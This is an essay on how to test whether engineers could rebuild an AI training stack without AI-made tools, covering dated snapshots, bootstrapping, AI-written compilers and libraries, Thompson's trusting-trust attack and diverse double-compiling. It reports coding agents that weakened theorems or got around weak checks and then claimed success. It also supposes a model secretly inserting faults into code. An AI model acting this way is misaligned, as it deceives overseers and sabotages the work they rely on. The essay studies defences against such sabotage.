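Even a good detector would not be enough to enforce a rule that allows nothing AI-made. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 files in the materials, and that the detector catches 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Removing every flagged file would leave 100 AI-written files in the materials and discard 450 human-written ones. A second scan with the same detector would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

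Searching for traces of AI is also error-prone. Bodkin and colleagues checked samples of changes flagged only by the name of the working copy. They could confirm AI involvement for 98% of those with the "copilot" prefix and 95% with "codex", but only 49% with "cursor" and 42% with "claude". The rest may still have involved AI, since a person might have chosen the name or continued an AI's work by hand.

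### A hundred packages

The problem gets worse because software depends on other software. If each of $n$ packages has a chance $p$ of containing AI-made material, and the packages are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is

$$P(\text{all clean}) = (1-p)^n$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of 100 packages has an independent 5% chance of containing AI-made material, the chance that none does is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. With a 1% chance for each package, it is still only 37%. Organisers would need to get the figure for each package down to about 0.7% to have even odds of a clean set.

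Independence is the weak assumption here, because packages share maintainers and development habits, so clean ones tend to occur together. In the extreme case where all 100 packages are clean or none is, a 5% chance that any one package isn't clean gives a 95% chance that the whole set is. The chance for real software is somewhere between 0.6% and 95%, and the organisers can't work out where from the formula alone.

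A figure of 5% is probably far too low for anything under active development, though. If each merged change has a 16.4% chance of showing a trace of AI, a project has a 17% chance of showing none after ten changes and about a 1 in 8,000 chance after fifty. These numbers are rough too, because AI users cluster in some projects. The current Linux kernel doesn't require an estimate, since its developers have tagged well over a thousand commits as AI-assisted.

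An AI can also rewrite an entire package between versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. In March 2026 its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI agent to rewrite it from scratch in about five working days. A similarity check found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. A team that installed version 7 would get an AI-written library, while an older version would be entirely or almost entirely human-written.

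### Freezing the materials at a past date

Organisers who can't tell which materials AI made can choose ones from before AI made much software or writing. They take a snapshot, a copy of software and documents as they stood on a chosen date, and give the team nothing newer.

A cutoff date of May 2021 avoids nearly all AI-written code, but early 2024 is too late. Deep TabNine, a code completion tool built on a large language model, was available in July 2019, though few people used it. GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group in June 2021 and to everyone in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November.

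Public archives make such a snapshot practical. Debian keeps dated copies of its packages going back to 2005, and Software Heritage stores copies of public source code and records when it collected them. Those collection dates are more reliable than the date on a commit, which the programmer's own computer sets and anyone can change. Debian's developers also signed lists of package fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) when they published the packages. If a package from 2021 still matches its fingerprint on the signed list, nobody has altered it since.

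Debian 11 would be a reasonable base for the eight engineers. It came out in August 2021, but its developers had stopped accepting most new software versions by March. The organisers would copy its packages and source code, check the fingerprints, add Nvidia's manuals from the same period and some printed textbooks, and then cut the network. They would also have to switch off a safety check that rejects expired package lists. The software would lack years of security fixes, which is another reason to keep the machines offline.

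A snapshot removes a lot of human work along with the AI's. A snapshot from May 2021 would include the running maximum that the engineer wanted to understand, which has been in print since 2018. But the paper that introduced FlashAttention, the best-known fast attention kernel, came out in May 2022. Without it, the team would have to remember or work out for themselves how to combine tiles, the running maximum and recomputation of intermediate results. The organisers could admit later papers one at a time if the authors vouched that they wrote them without AI. Otherwise, the organisers should set a speed target that takes the missing paper into account.

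### Building up from a 357-byte seed

A snapshot leaves the team with compilers that somebody else compiled. A compiler is usually compiled by an earlier version of itself, so its source code alone doesn't determine what the working program contains. Ken Thompson's 1984 argument about compilers with hidden faults starts from this fact. Bootstrapping addresses this problem by building the toolchain from a starting program so small that a person can check every byte.

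Linuxiac reports that Torvalds mocked AI bans by suggesting that the project should also forbid compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove they understand their programs. People who bootstrap software do start even lower, in machine code, but they do it to avoid trusting old binaries.

Guix, a Linux distribution that builds its packages from written recipes, completed what it calls a full-source bootstrap in April 2023. More than 22,000 packages and build steps then rested on a seed of 357 bytes. The main stages on an ordinary PC processor are these:

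| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0, the seed | Turns pairs of hexadecimal digits in a text file into bytes and skips the comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | Work out jump addresses from labels, so nobody has to count bytes by hand |
| M0 | Lets the programmer give instructions names |
| A small C compiler in assembly code | Translates a limited part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | Translates a larger part of C |
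| Mes | Runs the language Scheme, in which its authors wrote a fuller C compiler |
| TinyCC | Compiles C well enough to build old versions of standard tools |
| GCC 2.95, from 2001 | Provides a full C compiler |
| GCC 4.6, from 2013 | Provides a C++ compiler |
| Later versions of GCC | Compile current software |

Each program in the table translates the source of the next. The input to hex0 might contain the digits "B8" followed by a comment that explains the instruction, and hex0 writes out the single byte B8. An engineer with a processor manual could decode all 357 bytes of hex0 by hand in an afternoon. Old versions of GCC are necessary because its developers switched to C++ in 2013. Anyone who starts with only a C compiler has to build an older GCC first and use it to compile a newer one.

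A related project, live-bootstrap, automates much the same stages and ends with a working Linux system. The process takes hours on a fast desktop computer, and much of that time goes to compiling several versions of GCC. It needs almost no human work, so the eight engineers could start it one evening before the test.

The build also depends on software outside the seed. In the Guix version, hex0 runs on an existing Linux kernel, and a precompiled Scheme interpreter of many megabytes directs the build. live-bootstrap can avoid the existing kernel by starting with a kernel of a few kilobytes and building larger ones along the way. Both still depend on the firmware that starts the computer.

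Bootstrapping shows that the compiler came from certain source files, but an AI could have written those files. The organisers therefore still need a snapshot to supply old sources and recipes. Guix finished its bootstrap ten months after Copilot went on general sale, and in mid-2020, before Copilot, it still depended on about 60 megabytes of ready-made binaries. Someone would have to ask the people who wrote the later recipes whether they had used AI, or rewrite those recipes.

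Bootstrapping can also leave gaps higher in the software stack. With a modern GCC, the team can compile a Python interpreter, Debian's ordinary tools and LLVM. They can't compile Nvidia's toolkit, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source of the part that produces the GPU's machine instructions. A snapshot can include a closed compiler from May 2021, because the date is the evidence that it's not AI-made, but a bootstrap can't. AMD publishes most of its equivalent, ROCm, so a team that wanted both a snapshot and a bootstrap could use an AMD chip such as the MI100, which ROCm has supported since December 2020.

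Reproducible builds offer a further check on archived programs. Hatta describes a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and toolchain gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The organisers could rebuild part of Debian 11 with their bootstrapped compiler set to the same version and compare the results with the archived packages. A match would show that the archived program contains nothing its source doesn't account for. Many older packages don't build reproducibly, however, so a mismatch would often reflect only a different timestamp.

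### Older chips and closed firmware

New accelerators need new software, so the chips the team can use depend on the snapshot date. According to Nvidia's release notes, its CUDA toolkit added support for the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, in version 11.0 in 2020. Support for Hopper, the H100's generation, came with version 11.8 in October 2022, and compiler support for Blackwell came with version 12.8 in January 2025.

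| Snapshot date | AI coding tools already available | Newest Nvidia data-centre generation supported |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Almost none based on large language models | Volta (V100) |
| May 2021 | Early completion tools | Ampere (A100) |
| October 2022 | Copilot | Hopper (H100) |
| January 2024 | Copilot and chatbots | Hopper (H100) |

A partial workaround is to use an old compiler to produce an intermediate code called PTX, which a newer driver translates for a newer chip. But the newer driver is recent closed software, which the snapshot was supposed to exclude.

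Old chips would be fast enough for the eight engineers' small model. Karpathy's nanochat trains in about four hours on eight H100s. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so if training time scales with peak speed, the same job would take about 13 hours on eight A100s. On V100s it would take more than a day.

Training on the V100 would also add a step that engineers have to get right, because the chip lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format it does support turns very small derivatives into zero. Engineers usually prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large constant, which scales up the derivatives by the same factor, and dividing the derivatives by that constant after computing them. Those who learned the job on newer chips may never have needed to do this.

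AI has also been used to design chips. Nvidia reported in 2022 that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 instances of arithmetic circuits designed by a reinforcement-learning system. A strict version that covered hardware would have to exclude the H100 for that reason alone, whatever the snapshot date. Organisers could reasonably leave chip design out of the rule, since a team rebuilding software takes the chip as given, but they should state the exemption.

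AI-written code is harder to rule out in closed firmware. Processors, network cards, disks and GPUs all run small built-in programs whose source code is rarely published. Nvidia released source code for part of its Linux driver in 2022, but that part works with a large closed program that runs on the GPU. An old driver comes with an old copy of this program. Other firmware is stored in the device's memory, where the previous owner may have updated it after the snapshot date. The organisers can look for machines whose firmware hasn't been updated since that date, or accept the firmware and record its version.

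Hatta lists compiler versions, GPU design, the driver and the connections between chips among the things that determine a trained model's exact weights. The eight engineers need only a low enough loss, not identical weights, so this is less of an obstacle to them than to someone trying to reproduce a particular model. The organisers still have a reason to run the original system on the team's own hardware before setting the targets.

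### Whether old software is a fair test

Critics of the strict version can argue that it tests whether people can work with obsolete software. A team that passes with Debian 11 and A100s has shown that it could have built a training system in 2021. An AI company would need to repair a stack that runs on newer chips, whose fast kernels use different instructions. Hopper, for instance, has a dedicated unit for moving tiles of data, and Blackwell has a separate memory for matrix multiplication results. Someone can write a good A100 kernel without having used either.

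The objection also applies to failures. Engineers who have spent years with current tools might lose a week to an old compiler's missing features, and their failure would then reflect unfamiliarity with the tools more than lack of skill. Organisers can reduce this risk by having the team use the snapshot on a different task for a few weeks beforehand.

A person who can write the tensor library in 2021's C++ can very probably write it in today's, because the chain rule hasn't changed. The same is true of the training loop and mostly true of adding up derivatives across GPUs. Skill at writing the attention kernel carries over least, because the kernel's speed depends on the details of the chip. Passing the strict version is therefore decent evidence that a person could build four of the five parts with today's tools, and weaker evidence that they could build the kernel.

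The main reply to the critics is that only the strict version helps when people distrust AI-made material itself. Suppose a company found that one of its models had been inserting subtle faults into code for a year. It would need to know whether its engineers could rebuild from materials the model had never touched, and a test that let them use last month's compiler wouldn't show that. The company would also have to give up its newest chips, at least until people had rewritten the drivers, so requiring old hardware in the test would be realistic.

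That case also makes the date easier to choose. The company would be worried about models that could hide a fault, and the completion tools of 2021 and 2022 almost certainly couldn't. It could accept a snapshot from October 2022, with some Copilot-written code in it, so that it can use the H100. This breaks the literal rule against anything AI-made, but it keeps out the material the company has reason to fear.

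## The tool-permitted version: AI-written compilers and libraries may be run

The tool-permitted version lets the team of eight engineers run current compilers and libraries, including those that AI wrote. Organisers who don't suspect their tools of sabotage have little reason to limit the team to software from 2021.

The usual argument for allowing AI-written compilers and libraries is that engineers have long relied on compilers they neither wrote nor read. They could do so because anyone can test a compiler, and if it passes, it shouldn't matter who wrote it.

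The historical part is true. In *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, Bleecher Snyder (2026) remarks that most engineers have little idea how compilers work and don't need to know. Mainstream compilers may already contain AI-written code. The LLVM policy that Willison quotes lets contributors use AI tools as long as they have the right to license the result, and encourages them to review and understand it.

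But engineers have never been able to count on a compiler being correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing C compilers on random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. *CLIR* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 bugs are still discovered each year in LLVM, a mature compiler project.

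Engineers have relied on compilers being almost always correct, and on someone being able to fix them when they weren't. An AI-written compiler might be just as reliable but impossible for people to fix, which matters if the test is whether people can carry on without AI.

### The Claude C compiler

In February 2026 Carlini described how 16 AI agents at Anthropic had written a C compiler in two weeks. Each agent picked a task, claimed it with a text file so no other agent would take it, merged its changes with the others' and started again. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust and took nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model charges. Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests.

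The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, where all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard free compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. The selected files were fine if the kernel worked, and if it didn't, the script could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents work on different bugs, but it depended on a working compiler that people had already written.

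The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It also compiles SQLite, PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini lists several limits:

- One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for it exceeded 60, so it calls GCC for that stage.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's.
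- It builds many projects but not all of them, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- With every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off.

New features and bug fixes also frequently broke things that had worked before.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes a compiler writer's tests of the compiler on obscure corners of the C language, many of which it handled. The compiler's main weakness was accepting programs that a C compiler should reject, such as ones that declare the same variable twice. It also contained code for an optimisation that made no difference to the machine code he inspected.

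The compiler would be a poor tool for the eight engineers. It doesn't compile GPU kernels, the slow code it produces would put the speed target at risk, and the team would have to find mistakes that GCC would have reported.

Later AI-written compilers have been much cheaper. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) reports a C compiler of about 250,000 lines that cost $44 in model charges and took a little over 120 hours. It passed all of one public test suite and most of the LLVM and Csmith tests. In *Jasper rough cut* (2026), Lavena describes using agents to build a compiler for a new language, Jasper. It cost $1,398 and took about two hours of his time a day in September. He plans to rewrite the compiler in Jasper so that it can compile itself.

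### How much testing can show

Soon after Anthropic released its compiler, someone found that it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from the generator Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar one, YARPGen. John Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, reduced failing programs to a few lines each and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 more tests with each generator and found no more mistranslations.

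If a compiler mistranslates a fraction $p$ of the programs that a generator writes, the chance that $n$ of them in a row all come out right is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For $n = 200{,}000$, this falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, or 1 in 67,000. So Regehr's overnight runs are strong evidence that the repaired compiler fails on fewer than 1 in 67,000 programs of the kind the generators produce.

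They are weaker evidence about a tensor library. One of the 11 bugs affected the division of large unsigned integers by a constant, which a tensor library may use to work out which row of an array a number belongs to. An array with a score for each of 50,000 possible tokens at 65,536 positions has about 3.3 billion entries, and its higher indices are large enough to be at risk from this kind of bug. The same code would work on smaller arrays, so it could pass all the team's own tests and then fail in training.

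Lattner, who has spent much of his career on compilers, thought some of the Claude C Compiler's design choices were aimed at passing tests, and doubted that it would work well beyond them (*The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). Regehr's result suggests that the problem was less deep, since 11 fixes were enough for the compiler to pass the tests from two generators it had failed. But Regehr also expects more bugs of the same kind in parts of C that the generators don't cover.

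GPU compilers also have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that a version of Csmith for OpenCL, a language for GPU kernels, found more than 50 bugs, mostly in commercial compilers. The driver on the user's machine compiles these kernels when they run, so a kernel's author can't easily anticipate the compiler's bugs.

### VibeTensor

VibeTensor, the tensor library from Nvidia, is closer to what the eight engineers have to build. Xu and colleagues call it "fully generated", meaning that agents proposed and applied every change to the implementation. People did not review individual changes, and agents ran all the builds, tests and comparisons.

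By this definition, code can be fully generated regardless of its quality or whether anyone later studies it. The definition also excludes code that VibeTensor calls but its agents didn't write. For example, VibeTensor's optional routine for adding up derivatives across GPUs uses ready-made kernels from CUTLASS, another Nvidia library.

The release has about 202,000 non-blank lines. Besides the core, it includes about 54,000 lines of tests and 56,000 lines of GPU kernels with the code that exercises them. Xu and colleagues used it to train three small models, which reversed sequences, classified images and imitated Shakespeare. The training curves had much the same shape as PyTorch's, but training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long.

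Xu and colleagues blame the slowness on what they call a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are reasonable on their own combine into a slow whole. For example, a lock lets only one derivative computation run at a time, which makes errors less likely but can leave the GPU waiting for work. The kernels were not the main cause. In a training set-up modelled on nanochat, the AI-written attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in the forward pass and 1.26 times as fast when computing derivatives, though it was slower than PyTorch's on some small batches.

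So the organisers would have to run a whole training job with a library like this before approving it, not just test each part separately. Otherwise, they might give the team a speed target that the permitted tools can't reach.

### Why reading the source isn't enough

Tests can miss a deliberately hidden fault, because it may appear only in circumstances that the testers didn't think of. Reading the compiler's source code isn't enough either, as Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. People usually compile a compiler with an earlier version of itself, so a hidden change in the earlier version can carry over to its successors even if the source code shows no trace of it.

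Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He suggested in the lecture's subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. This is a problem for the claim that authorship doesn't matter, since no person wrote the code for VibeTensor or the Claude C compiler. There is no sign that either contains a hidden change, but organisers can't get the reassurance Thompson had in mind.

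### Checking a compiler with a second one

David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that doesn't depend on trusting the author, from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs a second compiler, T, which is independent of the compiler under suspicion, A. In the simplest case, the makers of A say that they compiled its source code, $s$, with A itself. The check then goes as follows:

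1. Compile $s$ with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the tester has the right source and settings.
2. Compile $s$ with T. The result is a new compiler, which Wheeler calls stage 1.
3. Compile $s$ again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

Stage 1 and A consist of different machine instructions, because T and A translate programs in different ways. But if A really came from $s$, both should behave as $s$ specifies, and so produce the same output from the same input. If $c(x, Y)$ stands for the result of compiling source $x$ with compiler $Y$, then

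$$c(s,\, c(s, T)) = A$$

A isn't used in the second or third step, so it can't pass on anything hidden. If A contains something that isn't in $s$, the comparison will show a difference.

Wheeler tried this on GCC, using Intel's C compiler as T. The results matched exactly, but only after he corrected GCC's build procedure, which hadn't been recompiling everything it should have. He also tried it on a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate hidden change, and the comparison revealed the change.

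The check makes three main assumptions: T contains no hidden change that affects this compilation, T supports the language features $s$ uses, and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Because of the third assumption, even a timestamp in the output can prevent a match.

A match proves, under those assumptions, that A behaves as its source code specifies. It doesn't prove that the source code is correct or harmless, so somebody still has to read it. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 330 hours to read the Claude C compiler. A mismatch means that an assumption failed or that A differs from its source, and finding out which can take a long time.

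AI agents wrote the Claude C compiler in Rust, so the first thing to check would be the Rust compiler that built it. T would then have to be a second Rust compiler, which is harder to find than a second C compiler.

AI makes a second compiler much cheaper. T can be slow and needs to compile only one program, so something like Cheng's $44 compiler might be good enough. The difficulty is getting a compiler that is independent of existing ones. Lattner found that the Claude C compiler closely follows the design of LLVM and GCC, and he believes it is largely a translation of them into Rust.

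*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how independently AI-written programs fail. The researchers had coding agents from several companies write 69 versions of one program to the same specification, then ran the 48 that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A similar 1986 experiment with human programmers also found more shared failures than independence would predict, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

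Wheeler had already considered the human experiment and argued that it doesn't undermine his check. Two compilers are very unlikely to develop the same elaborate self-preserving change by accident, and an ordinary bug in T would usually cause a mismatch, which somebody would investigate. That reasoning also covers accidental bugs in two AI-written compilers, but not deliberate ones. If the organisers suspect a model of hiding faults, T can't be a compiler written by that model.

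An old compiler would be a better choice. Wheeler (2010) points out in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a compiler from long before A existed is unlikely to contain anything aimed at A. Organisers who have decided not to give the team a 2021 snapshot could still use a compiler from one to check the tools they permit.

### What a machine-checked proof would add

Diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler matches its source, and testing shows that it handles the programs somebody tried. A correctness proof shows that, for every program the compiler accepts, the translated program does only what the original could have done. An ordinary program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

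The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler written by people, who also wrote its proof. According to an account quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Csmith's makers found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, but about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the proved part.

AI has made such proofs far quicker to write. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports guiding an AI to write a proof of about 7,800 lines for one step of a compiler in roughly 96 hours. Experts had spent several months proving a similar step, and the AI used their proof as a template. In November, *SafeJIT* (2026) described an engine that compiles programs as they run, with a proof of memory safety that extends to its machine code. AI agents wrote both the engine and the proof under one researcher's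 guidance.

The most detailed account is of Axon, a small compiler for a Fortran-like language. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how an AI wrote all of it in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. About 31,000 of Axon's 38,000 lines are theorems and their proofs. Rinard didn't read the proved code, because the proof checker had accepted it.

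Somebody still has to read the parts that the proof assumes are correct. These include about 200 lines that define what Axon programs mean, 500 that describe the processor, and 1,200 that read the program in and print the result. That is far fewer than 100,000 lines, but an error in them can invalidate the proof's guarantee. At one point Axon stored values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves. An ordinary test found the bug, but a proof could easily have missed it because the description of the processor didn't include the operating system's rules.

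Another gap matters more for AI software because matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of combined multiply-and-add operations. Axon's proof models each of these as two operations with rounding after each, but the real processor rounds only once, so the proof doesn't guarantee the exact numbers the chip will produce. The difference is tiny and shouldn't affect whether the eight engineers reach their loss target.

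AI-written proofs also need a check on what they prove. When a proof got difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened the theorem or left part of it unproved. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software with proofs. The agents tried to get around weak checks and then reported success. Some defects were found only through tests or human review of the specifications.

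A proof therefore answers most of the correctness objection to permitting AI-written tools, because a reader can ignore who wrote the proved code. It does little to help people repair or adapt that code without AI. If the team had to adapt Axon to a different chip without AI, they would start with 31,000 lines of proof that even the person who supervised it hadn't read.

### A library that already contains the answer

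Suppose the engineer responsible for the attention kernel finds a function called "attention" in a permitted library. She calls it and passes the speed test without rebuilding anything. VibeTensor's agents did much the same when they used CUTLASS's kernels to add up derivatives.

AI-written libraries are getting better. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes agents that write GPU kernels by searching through many attempts. The agents produced correct kernels for all 235 problems in a benchmark. On the 209 problems with public rankings, the kernels ran 4.4 times as fast as the reference versions. A team with such a library would have little reason to write its own.

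Organisers can prevent this by permitting only tools that sit below the layer being rebuilt. For the eight engineers, the rule might work like this:

| Part to rebuild | The team may run | The team may not run |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor library | Compilers for the processor and the GPU | PyTorch, VibeTensor |
| Attention kernel | A kernel language and its compiler | Any library with an attention function |
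| Multi-GPU communication | The driver's functions for copying data between chips | Libraries that already add up derivatives across chips |
| Training loop | A language interpreter, libraries for reading files | Ready-made training frameworks |
| Inference server | The operating system's networking, a general web library | Ready-made model servers |

The rule applies to human-written libraries as well, since the team would skip the same work by calling PyTorch.

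One drawback is that layers aren't always distinct. PyTorch's own compiler can recognise some hand-written versions of attention and replace them with a built-in kernel, so even a compiler can contain the answer. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026) discusses "megakernels", which combine the steps of running a model, and asks whether machine-learning compilers are still necessary if agents can optimise models directly. A system built that way may have no separate attention kernel, and so no layer below one. The developers of TVM, a machine-learning compiler, answer that agents still benefit from a small, stable compiler underneath them. If they are right, organisers will still have a lower layer to permit.

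Organisers also have to check that a permitted compiler isn't a language model. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates using a language model in place of the compiler for Triton, a kernel language. A team that ran one would get live help, because the model would generate new code in response to theirs. Pike argues in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* that language models are too unreliable, expensive and opaque for this job. Whether or not he is right, the rule should distinguish between a tool that an AI wrote and an AI used in place of one.

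The other main cost is that the team loses PyTorch as a reference. VibeTensor's agents had it, so in this respect the eight engineers face a harder task than the AI did. They can still check a derivative by changing one weight slightly in each direction and measuring the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}$$

This works, but it takes two runs of the model for every weight, so it's practical only for small samples. It would be fairer for the organisers to run PyTorch beforehand and give the team a file of inputs and correct outputs. The team could check its answers against the file but couldn't call PyTorch to produce them.

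### A tool that breaks

On the fourth day, the team's training loss stops falling. Two engineers spend a day checking their own code before discovering that the compiler has mistranslated a division. They can rewrite that line to avoid the bug, fix the compiler, or switch to another.

Most programmers would rewrite the line, and the tool-permitted version allows it. But the compiler would still be broken, and the team may not notice the next mistranslation. Fixing the compiler could be very hard. Regehr, who knows as much about compiler bugs as almost anyone, left all 11 fixes to Codex and said that he didn't care to try to understand the code. Carlini also relied on AI for repairs, and *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes how an agent repaired bugs in Axon. These cases don't show whether people could have fixed the bugs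 themselves.

If the test is about carrying on without AI, organisers could require the team to be able to repair or replace every tool it runs. Taken literally, this would take an enormous amount of work. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on the part of a compiler that reads C and was still fixing bugs a year later. The eight engineers would have to do that for every compiler, library and driver they use, on top of the rebuild. The rule would also exclude Nvidia's compiler, since outsiders don't have all of its source code.

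Replacing a tool usually takes less work. If the team has an archived version of GCC that can compile its code, it can switch in an afternoon, and a bootstrapped toolchain could be the last resort. For GPU tools, the only alternatives may be an older version or another maker's chip. In those cases the organisers should either accept the dependency and disclose it, or choose different hardware.

The rebuild's organizers could also test whether the engineers can repair the permitted tools. Before the rebuild, they could pick one tool at random, plant a bug in it and give two of the engineers a week to fix or replace it. The team wouldn't know in advance which tool would be chosen, so it would have to think about all of them. A single trial would provide little evidence about the other tools, but it would take two weeks of engineers' time rather than years.

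### Running a tool without reading it

The tool-permitted version lets the engineers run AI-made tools but not read AI-written documents. Fixing a compiler requires reading its source code, so it matters whether source code counts as a document.

The Claude C compiler is fairly easy to handle, because the team needs only the compiled program and the organisers can withhold the repository. The repository contains a lot of explanation of how to build a compiler. Each of its 32 source directories has a README file, and Shape of Code found that these average 560 lines, which makes about 18,000 lines in total.

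Many libraries can't be divided like that. Python normally runs programs from their source files, and when something fails, it prints the lines that led to the error, including lines from inside the library. Triton needs a kernel's text to compile it. CUTLASS consists mostly of C++ source files that the compiler has to read every time. An engineer who looks up how to call a function in one of these libraries may see a complete GPU kernel. Even a function's name, such as "softmax with running maximum", can reveal something about how it works.

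The organisers could have a person write a short list of each library's functions and the inputs they accept, and ask the team to work from that. Writing the list would take weeks for a large library, and the team would still see source code in error messages. The organisers could instead ban AI-written libraries that don't work without visible source, but this would exclude much of the Python software that the tool-permitted version was meant to allow.

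The layer rule reduces the problem. If every permitted tool sits below the part being rebuilt, its source code shouldn't contain the answer, and an engineer who accidentally reads some of it gains little. Organisers could then let the team open a tool's source only after the team has reported a fault in that tool, and record which files it opens. They would still have to decide how to handle the comments in those files, because an AI may have written them to explain the ideas the team is supposed to supply.

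## The documentation-permitted version: AI-written comments, designs and manuals may be read

The documentation-permitted version lets the team read AI-written comments, manuals, design documents and records of past faults. Organisers no longer have to hide library source files or find out who wrote a manual. But "documentation" covers everything from a list of function names to a complete recipe, so they still have to decide how much of the rebuild a document may spell out. This version already excludes anything prepared for the test, such as the printed answer book. However, a company's ordinary files can also contain a recipe, for instance in its disaster recovery plans.

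### Five grades of document

The attention kernel is a good place to compare documents because much of its difficulty comes down to one idea, the running maximum. Besides that maximum, $m$, the kernel keeps two other values for each row of scores: a running sum, $\ell$, and a running weighted total of the rows of $V$, $o$. When it reaches a tile with scores $s_j$ and matching rows $v_j$, it updates all three:

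$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_j s_j\right)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}$$

$$o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier sums. Suppose the first tile has scores of 1 and 3, and the second has a single score of 5. The sum $\ell$ is 1.135 after the first tile and $e^{-2} \times 1.135 + 1 = 1.154$ after the second, the same as if the kernel had processed all three scores at once. After the last tile, the kernel divides $o$ by $\ell$.

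| Document | What it contains about the kernel | What it leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Interface reference | The function's name, the shapes and number formats of its inputs, the values it returns | The algorithm, the derivatives and everything about speed |
| Code comments | Remarks such as "rescale the total when the row maximum rises" | The formulas, the layout of data on the chip, the order of the steps |
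| Design rationale | Why the kernel works in tiles, why it recomputes scores instead of storing them, which alternatives were slower | The code, the tile sizes for this chip, the debugging |
| Incident log | Past faults with their symptoms, causes and repairs | The first working version |
| Step-by-step instructions | The formulas, tile sizes, order of operations and a check for each stage | Typing, and anything the author got wrong or left out |

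Even an interface reference can reveal implementation details. Many attention functions return an extra number for each row, $m + \log \ell$. An engineer who wonders why may well work out that the derivative calculation uses it to recompute the softmax weights, so the kernel doesn't have to store them.

The original's comments are inside the locked source code, so the team will mostly see comments in the libraries it runs. Organisers could extract the original's comments into a separate file, but if they were kept in order, they would outline the kernel fairly well.

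A design rationale can save an engineer more thought than comments do, even if it contains no code. For example, an engineer might read there that at 65,536 positions, one table of scores has about 4.3 billion entries and takes up 8.6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. That engineer won't spend a week writing a kernel that stores the table.

Incident logs become very useful to an engineer only once a kernel has failed. For example, a kernel often has to ignore some positions, such as the padding in front of a short text, and does so by setting their scores to minus infinity. If the whole first tile is padding, $m$ and $m'$ are both minus infinity. Subtracting one from the other gives "not a number", which then spreads through the whole model. The team could easily lose two days to this, but a log that lists the symptom and the repair might cut that to ten minutes.

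### Where passing becomes transcription

An engineer given the rationale still chooses the tile sizes, decides which values to keep in the chip's fast memory and finds her own mistakes. If she is given step-by-step instructions, somebody else has done all of that. Most documents fall in between, and how much work they spare her depends on the target. The three formulas above are nearly all she needs to produce correct output, but they are only a starting point if she has to reach a set speed.

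A document can also reveal an answer by accident. One task in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. The specification included formulas for the exact solution, and a 134-line program evaluated these formulas instead of simulating the flow. It also reported a fixed zero for an error measure, which the grading program accepted without checking. After someone renamed one output field, the 134-line program passed in full.

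Organisers can check whether the documents amount to a recipe by giving them, before the test, to a competent programmer who has never written a GPU kernel. If that person meets the targets by following them, they do. Once the team's kernel works, organisers can also ask for a change, such as making each position attend only to the previous 1,024. An engineer who understands the kernel will see that it can now skip whole tiles and needs care at the edges of the window, while one who copied it will first have to study how it works.

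### A theory that lives in its makers

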